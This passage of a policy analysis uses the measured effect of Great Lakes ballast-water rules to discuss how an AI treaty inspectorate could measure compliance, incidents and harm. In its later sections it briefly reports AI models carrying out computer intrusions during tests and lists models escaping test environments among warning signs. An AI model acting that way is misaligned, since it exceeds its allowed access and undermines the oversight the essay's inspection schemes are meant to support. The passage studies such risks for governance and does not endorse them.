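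Canada closed this gap in 2006, and the United States in 2008, by requiring ships from overseas to flush even nearly empty tanks with sea water until the salinity reached 30 parts per thousand. Officials inspected every ship to enforce the rule. *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion* (Ricciardi and MacIsaac, 2022) compared three 13-year periods.

| Period | Ballast rules | Newly detected species |
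|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | Mostly voluntary or none | 19 |
| 1994–2006 | Exchange at sea, with "empty" ships exempt | 26 |
| 2007–2019 | Flushing for all ships from overseas | 4 |

The fall from 26 to 4, or 85 per cent, is very unlikely to be luck. If species had kept turning up independently at the 1994–2006 rate, the chance of finding four or fewer in the next 13 years would have been about one in nine million.

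Ricciardi and MacIsaac also found that no change in water temperature, ship traffic or biologists' search effort accounted for the fall. Samples taken from ballast tanks before and after flushing showed that it greatly reduced the number and variety of organisms. This supports the link between the rule and the fall by showing how the rule could have worked.

The ballast rules may not explain the whole decline. Ricciardi and MacIsaac attribute about 65 per cent of invasions since 1959 to ballast. If the same share applied in 1994–2006, about nine of the 26 species arrived by other routes. A perfect ballast rule would not have stopped those nine, yet biologists found only four new species by any route in the following period. The chance of four or fewer when one expects nine is about 5 per cent, so the difference could be luck. Ballast may also have brought more than 65 per cent of the species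 in 1994–2006, or public education and bans on selling certain animals may have helped. Ricciardi accepts that such measures could have contributed, but considers the ballast rules the overwhelming cause.

Later figures suggest that the improvement has lasted. Canadian Geographic reports four new non-native aquatic species between 2014 and 2023. The *State of the Great Lakes 2025 Report* (2026), by the Canadian and US governments, rates the prevention of invasions as good but the impact of invasive species as poor, because the species already there are still spreading and doing damage. A rule that succeeds in limiting new arrivals can therefore leave total harm almost unchanged for decades.

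The Great Lakes record is good evidence for covering and checking every ship. It is much weaker evidence about D-2, because the rules were regional, specified a process and came before treatment systems were common. Flushing also suits the lakes particularly well, since salt water kills many freshwater organisms and the marine species it brings in cannot breed there. It would protect a seaport less.

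### Counting arrivals by their discovery

Biologists count species when they find them, which may be years after they arrive. Costello, Drake and Lodge (2007), in *Evaluating an Invasive Species Policy*, built this lag into a model of the Great Lakes. If biologists have the same chance p of finding an established species each year, the chance that they first find it k years after it arrives is

P(k) = p(1 − p)^k

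and the average lag is 1/p − 1 years. With p at 25 per cent, the average is three years. With p at 2 per cent, it is 49 years.

The model also measured introductions per ship, because traffic had roughly halved since the mid-1980s. Costello and colleagues fitted it to 24 animal species found between 1959 and 2000. Their best estimate was that introductions had risen by 22 per cent after ballast exchange began, but the data were consistent with anything from a doubling to a complete stop. They showed that species discovered after the 1993 rule could equally have arrived before it, although critics had treated each new discovery as proof that the rule had failed.

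Ricciardi (2023) notes that people recognised the failure of the 1993 rule only in the years that followed. Until then, governments had no reliable way to tell whether the rule was working.

A lag between arrival and discovery could also explain the fall after 2006, but only if it were fairly long, which fits the data badly. If two species a year had been arriving until the end of 2006, with an average lag of nine years, about 18 undiscovered species would have been living in the lakes by then. Biologists would have found about 13 of them by 2019 even if no more had arrived, but they found only four species in all. The lag is therefore probably short for the kinds of species that biologists look for, unless biologists had become much worse at finding them.

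Some species escape notice for much longer. The spiny water flea, a small predator that can upset a lake's whole food web, first turned up in Lake Ontario in 1982, and most biologists assumed that ballast had brought it. In September 2026, Kontou, Ascough and colleagues reported in *Rewriting the history of the invasive spiny water flea in North America* that they had found its spines in the mud of seven Ontario lakes, in layers dating back at least to the late 19th century. They also found its DNA in old layers, and radiocarbon dating confirmed that the oldest spines they tested formed before the nuclear tests of the 1950s. A lake may hold several million of the animals before a net catches one.

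Kontou and colleagues also doubt that ballast brought the species, because nobody has found it in the ballast of ships from overseas. They accept that later arrivals may have strengthened a population already there. Removing this one species from Ricciardi and MacIsaac's first period would hardly change their result, but the case shows how a long-established species can be recorded as a new invader.

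Slow reporting adds to the lag. According to The Wildlife Society's *Are biological invasions slowing down*, biologists may hold specimens of new species for years before reporting them, so an apparent slowdown in invasions can partly reflect a backlog of unreported specimens.

### Too early to judge D-2

D-2 has applied to all ships only since September 2024, and most of the data in the latest Great Lakes report end in 2022 or 2023, so invasion counts cannot yet show what the standard has achieved. Bailey and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of a benefit, since treatment seems to produce fewer very dirty discharges than the earlier methods did.

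Biologists will not soon be able to tell from the Great Lakes whether D-2 has reduced invasions, because so few new species now arrive there. At the recent rate of four in 13 years, they would need almost ten years without a discovery to say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen further. Even if D-2 stopped every invasion from the day it applied to all ships, they could not say this until about 2034. They could tell sooner in seas where invasions are more frequent, but only where they have searched consistently.

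The Convention also leaves other routes open. The Halifax experts described organisms attached to hulls as another major route, for which international rules are still developing. People can also introduce species to the Great Lakes by releasing aquarium pets, bait and fish sold live as food. Grass carp, which escaped from fish farms in the southern United States, already breed in rivers that flow into Lake Erie. If hulls bring more species to a coast while ballast brings fewer, the total could stay the same even though the treaty works. Researchers therefore need to record how each species probably arrived as well as when they found it.

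### What an AI inspectorate could measure

An AI treaty would need separate measures of whether the checks operate, whether developers obey the rules, and whether less harm follows. The numbers of inspections and recorded violations are poor measures of any of these, because both rise when inspectors work harder, as they did in the 2025 ballast campaign.

Random checks with published results would be more informative. If inspectors thoroughly examined 300 declared training runs chosen at random and found no violation, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of declared runs broke the rules. Port States could have made a similar estimate for D-2 years ago if they had sampled ships at random.

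Undeclared runs need a different test. A few senior officials on each side could agree to hide some practice runs, without telling the inspectors where or when, and see how many the inspectors found. If they found nine out of ten, the true detection rate would probably be above 60 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but better than the guess governments would otherwise have to make. The exercise would be expensive, and each side would need assurance that the other was not passing off a real run as practice.

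Drafters should also decide in advance what each check can prevent. For example, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had carried out intrusions during tests. Measuring training compute would not have prevented these intrusions, because the models already existed, but checking that test environments were sealed off from the internet might have. Continued intrusions under a treaty that only limited compute would therefore not show that the compute limit had failed.

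### Harms that leave traces

Computer intrusions are relatively easy to count. Each has a victim, a rough date and often records on the machines involved, so investigators can sometimes reconstruct what happened. Some deliberate misuse of AI can be counted in the same way. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them.

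These cases are evidence that advanced models can already do real damage, but much weaker evidence of how often they do, because the public learned of them through company disclosures. Suppose that after a treaty the true number of incidents fell from 40 a year to 30, while the share companies reported rose from 25 to 60 per cent. Reports would rise from 10 to 18, and the treaty would look like a failure. An inspectorate could correct for this by auditing a random sample of company logs to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

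A test of whether AI rules reduced harm would also have to account for growth in use. Costello and colleagues counted invasions per thousand ships, and the AI equivalent might be incidents per million hours of work by AI agents. Both the rate and the total matter, because if use grows tenfold while the rate halves, the systems have become safer but people suffer five times as many incidents.

### Harms that may leave none

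Other harms may go unnoticed until they are severe. A developer may not know that someone has stolen its weights, and a group that gets a model's help with a pathogen may do nothing visible for months.

A period without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of safety if that kind of catastrophe has never happened. Even with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, there would be a 6 per cent chance of ten years without one. A treaty could therefore go a decade without a catastrophe even though the risk was higher than any government would knowingly accept. Nobody could wait for the outcome and then compare the periods before and after, as Ricciardi and MacIsaac did.

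Governments would have to rely on warning signs instead, such as attempts to steal weights, models escaping from test environments, and dangerous abilities found in testing. These signs are useful only if they tend to appear before the harm, and nobody has seen enough cases of the worst AI harms to know whether they do. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that even an outside reviewer with access to unpublished evidence cannot treat an absence of warning signs as reassuring.

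The spiny water flea lived in Canadian lakes for decades before conditions changed and its numbers grew. A published model might similarly seem harmless until someone gives it better tools or finds a new way to use it. Testers would have to retest old models as methods improve, since a good result at release may no longer hold.

### A record of damage or a forecast

The case for the ballast treaty rested on damage that had already happened. By the time governments adopted it in 2004, zebra mussels had been blocking American water pipes for 15 years. Officials could cite the bills, and biologists had a list of species with their dates and probable routes of arrival. The case for limiting AI training relies much more on forecasts. Intrusions into a few organisations do not by themselves justify a cap on compute that might cost developers billions of dollars, and the disasters that would justify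 one have not occurred. If the forecasts are wrong, a treaty based on them would cost developers money and bring no measurable benefit.

But the ballast record was so convincing partly because governments acted too late to remove the mussels. People who study AI get some kinds of warning sooner than ecologists did. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, whereas biologists usually learned that a species could take over a lake only after it had begun to do so. The European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic within months of their disclosures, a much shorter delay than most in the history of biological invasions.

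The second argument seems stronger for incident reporting, secure test environments and protection of weights than for a cap. Those rules address harms or near misses that people have already seen, and they cost little compared with a cap. The case for a cap still depends mostly on how much one trusts forecasts about more capable models, although test results can strengthen or weaken the evidence for those forecasts as the models arrive.

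Whichever rules governments choose, they should start measuring before the rules take effect. Researchers can no longer collect the missing data on organism density in ballast water from before the ballast rules. Governments could ask AI developers now for incident counts, hours of use and results from a fixed set of tests. They could also phase in inspections, choosing at random which computing clusters to inspect first. For a year or two, they could compare inspected clusters with those still waiting, at least on violations and minor incidents, which are common enough to count.
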